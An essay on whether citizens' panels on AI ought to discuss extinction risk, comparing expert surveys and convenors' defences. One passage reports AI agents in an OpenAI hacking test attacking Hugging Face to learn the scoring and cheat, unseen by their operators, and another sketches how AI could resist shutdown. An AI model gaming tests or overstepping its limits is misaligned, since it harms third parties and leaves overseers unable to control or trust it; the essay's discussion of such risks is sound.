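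AI Impacts, a research group in California, asks researchers directly how likely the worst outcomes are. Its latest survey took place in December 2024, five months after the other survey closed, but came out only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

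Both teams surveyed people who publish AI research, and about nine in ten of those they emailed didn't respond, so the results may not represent the field. The two results are compatible, because half of researchers could think there is at least a one-in-ten chance of something as bad as extinction even if only a few rank extinction as their top worry.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the organisers of the AI Impacts surveys focus on existential risk, treat researchers as if they could see into the future, and hide how uncertain people are by asking for a probability. They have a point. In the latest survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date moved to 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*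 (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of such wording effects and of bias in who takes part.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that in 2023 three versions of the risk question all had median answers of 5% or 10%, so the result doesn't depend on one wording. But someone with no idea of the answer may write 10% because it sounds cautious. A convenor therefore shouldn't tell a panel that there is a 10% chance of extinction. The convenor could accurately say that about half the researchers who answered one large survey put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more, and that other researchers think such numbers mean very little.

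The third study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds with 272 specialists in AI risk in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies carried on as they were.

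These estimates are much less alarming than they sound, because a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, as did more than a million deaths. The specialists put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 12.8% for false information, which nobody expects to cause human extinction by then. The figure for "dangerous capabilities", such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or design weapons, was 21.5%. The specialists may also have been more worried than other experts, since some had volunteered and they rated only risks they knew well. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, had produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date.

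The Delphi study bears on the 3% figure because it shows that a ranking of worries is a poor substitute for an estimate of harm. The specialists also chose the three risks that concerned them most, and the resulting order differed from their severity ranking. Overreliance on AI came eighth among their concerns but twentieth in severity. Part of the gap may arise because everyone could choose any concern, whereas only those with relevant knowledge rated a risk's severity.

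| Survey | Respondents | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 3,718 AI researchers, mid-2024 | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% existential risk; 4.0% alignment and control |
| AI Impacts | 1,489 AI researchers, December 2024 | Chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI risk specialists, late 2025 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, including losses over $100 billion | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

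Jack Stilgoe, one of the seven people who spoke to the People's Panel, also co-wrote the paper on the 3% survey. The survey came after the panel and can't have shaped it, but it is better evidence of his outlook than his job title. He and his colleagues recommended against speculating about future risks, so he probably wouldn't have argued hard for taking extinction seriously. But a joint paper published more than two years after the panel doesn't show what he told the members.

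Expert opinion can justify spending more time on misuse, misinformation and jobs than on extinction, but it can't justify leaving extinction out, because the one survey that seems to support leaving it out measured something else.

### The risk was too hypothetical to discuss

People deliberate best when they have evidence to examine. A panel on facial recognition can study error rates, question a supplier and hear from a man the police arrested by mistake. In 2023, a panel on runaway AI could have heard only about machines that nobody had built. Lay people would have struggled to tell a sound prediction from a gripping one, and might have sided with whoever told the better story.

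This was a respectable defence at the time, since even the delegates at Bletchley weren't sure that anyone could build such a machine. But some relevant facts weren't hypothetical. Frank recalls a July 2023 post in which Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that there was no solution for steering a superintelligent AI or for "preventing it from going rogue". They hoped to find one by 2027. Lay people can have a view on what a company should do after writing that, even if they don't know whether such a machine is possible.

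Convenors also use hypotheticals when it suits them. The Brussels jury spent three days on an imaginary system for rationing electricity, and the People's Panel wrote postcards from 2028. The problem in 2023 was real, but the right response was to present catastrophe carefully as a disputed possibility, with somebody to argue each side.

Events in 2026 greatly weakened the defence. The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, arose from a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around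 700 took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article from September, adds that the OpenAI researchers in charge of the test didn't know this was happening. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

These incidents show that AI agents can break through limits their operators set, cooperate in large numbers and attack a real company before the people responsible notice. A sceptic could fairly have called this science fiction in 2023.

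The published accounts of the attack on Hugging Face show much less about catastrophe. They describe agents trying to beat a test, not trying to gain power or to stop anyone switching them off. The agents were taking part in a hacking exercise, so their hacking is less surprising. Bloomberg also pointed to gaps in OpenAI's testing procedures, which better engineering might close. To cause a lasting loss of human control, AI systems would have to obtain computers and money, keep them against determined opposition and resist every attempt to shut them down, and the attack is little evidence that they could.

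But many safety researchers expect a machine that causes harm while pursuing a goal somebody gave it, not one that hates people. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes the July attack as partly what such people had long worried about. A sceptic can call it an ordinary security failure. Both readings are reasonable, and a panel could compare them without technical training.

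Some specialists became more outspoken. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, who now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, said publicly that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the largest laboratories, one of whom compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss.

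None of this is independent evidence that catastrophe is likely. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a broader sign of unease, a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. However, people can favour a slower pace for many reasons, including concern about jobs.

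Bloomberg said that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone and that it probably won't, but that the odds are still worryingly high. A convenor could print that in a briefing paper. The Edinburgh Exchange met four months before the attack on Hugging Face, so its organisers couldn't have discussed it. Anyone planning a general panel on AI now can include the attack, so they can no longer say that there is nothing concrete to discuss.

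### Panels should discuss what they can judge and somebody can change

A convenor might accept all this and still object that a session on extinction would waste the participants' time. A city council can change how it buys software, but it can't stop a laboratory in California. If residents give up four days to recommend a halt to superintelligence and the council ignores their report, they may reasonably conclude that public dialogue is a sham. On this view, a good convenor chooses questions that lay people can judge and that whoever commissioned the dialogue can act on.

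Evidence from the safety side appears to support this. In a message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, Americans saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst overall, though weapons of mass destruction had some appeal. If even campaigners against catastrophe find that concrete harms engage people better, it is hard to blame a convenor for starting with those harms.

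But the researchers wanted to know which short message would make somebody sign a petition or contact a representative. Panel members have days to ask questions, and they don't need to find a subject appealing to judge it well. People would probably find pensions dull in a test like this, yet a panel could discuss them sensibly. Inequality also did badly in the message test, and no ethics-led convenor would drop it for that reason.

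The argument about what participants can judge can also support including catastrophe. In the post *What an AI citizens’ assembly should and should not decide*, Xiyue calls assemblies "exceptionally well suited" to deciding how much risk a society will bear. Assemblies work slowly, which is a handicap in an emergency but an advantage when people are weighing values. Xiyue's example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals while debating who should carry the burden.

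The comparison is imperfect because members of the French convention could rely on broad scientific agreement about the climate, while a panel on AI has nothing similar. If specialists disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in a million, it is hard for panel members to say how much of this risk they would accept.

Facilitators can avoid much of this by asking about conditions, because members can answer such questions without settling which experts are right. They might ask what a company should have to prove before it trains a more powerful system if experts can't agree on the danger, and who should judge whether its evidence is good enough. They might also ask whether faster cures for cancer would be worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control.

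The Delphi study also raises a good question for lay people, which is how responsible some companies should be, such as those that supply computing power. Its specialists disagreed about this, and Saeri and colleagues consider the disagreement largely one about values that more data won't resolve. They also note that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management systems. Experts can estimate that chance, but whether it is tolerable is a judgement about what people should have to live with.

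Convenors don't consistently limit dialogues to what the commissioner can change. The People's Panel recommended a global governing body for AI, which no British organisation could create by itself, and nobody told the members to stick to smaller matters. A national government can also do more about severe risks than a city council can. It can require tests, pay for research and negotiate with other countries.

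The usefulness defence is therefore sound for dialogues with a narrow remit, but there is little reason to object to those. It is weak for a dialogue that asks what a country should do about AI, where it mostly supports choosing the right question about catastrophe rather than leaving catastrophe out.

### The safety field hardly ever asked the public

Ethics-led convenors can also point out that critics of this omission could have run their own panels. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says that safety work has traditionally excluded the public "by design". Researchers, executives and policymakers talked among themselves, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build dangerous systems.

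The fear had some basis, since *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the danger, helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But some insiders admit that the secrecy did harm. In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts about two years ago, the field's insularity was one of the mistakes they mentioned most. Others still defend keeping the public at a distance. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a popular movement would take up everybody's concerns and drop extinction, and that non-experts lack the background to contribute productively.

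An ethicist could fairly reply that organisations like Connected by Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute asked ordinary people what they thought while much of the safety field doubted this was worth the effort. This difference also helps explain the speaker lists, because convenors often didn't already know safety researchers.

But some safety advocates did speak to the public. On the first day of the People's Panel, they held a public meeting near Bletchley Park. More recently, some of the most pessimistic researchers have turned to public campaigning. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, toured with the book and spoke at a protest in San Francisco.

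More important, safety organisations are responsible for failing to organise panels, but a one-sided panel harms its own members and anyone who relies on its report. If a trade union never asks to speak at a council's hearing on factory safety, the council still needs to find somebody who can explain the workers' side. This defence is a good answer to safety advocates who complain that others neglected their subject, but it gives a convenor no reason to leave the subject out.

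### The counterweight defence with the subjects swapped

The counterweight argument is the strongest defence of the People's Panel because it doesn't depend on how likely catastrophe is. It is therefore worth applying the symmetry test to it, keeping the design of the dialogue and swapping the subjects.

Suppose the British government had held its 2023 summit on discrimination, surveillance and jobs, with one session on loss of control. A safety charity brings eleven people to a programme of talks nearby and asks for their verdict on AI. None of the seven speakers it invites specialises in bias or employment. The eleven watch a recording of the summit's closing session but have no time to read the printed conclusions. When an ethicist complains, the charity replies that ministers have just spent two days on discrimination and that somebody had to cover the rest.

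The ethicist would probably accept that as a reason for the charity to hold its event, but she would object that the panel's eleven members weren't at the summit, so its speakers did nothing to inform them. If the charity later quoted the panel's recommendations as what the public wants from AI, she would ask why nobody had explained to the members how a biased system can leave someone without a job.

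She might not object if the charity had called it a panel on the risks the summit neglected, and had said so to the members on the first day and at the top of the report. Readers would then know not to take the panel's silence on bias as the public's opinion. Connected by Data could have labelled its panel the same way. But its facilitators announced a "verdict on AI", and to reach one the members needed to hear the case for worrying about catastrophe from somebody who could answer their questions.
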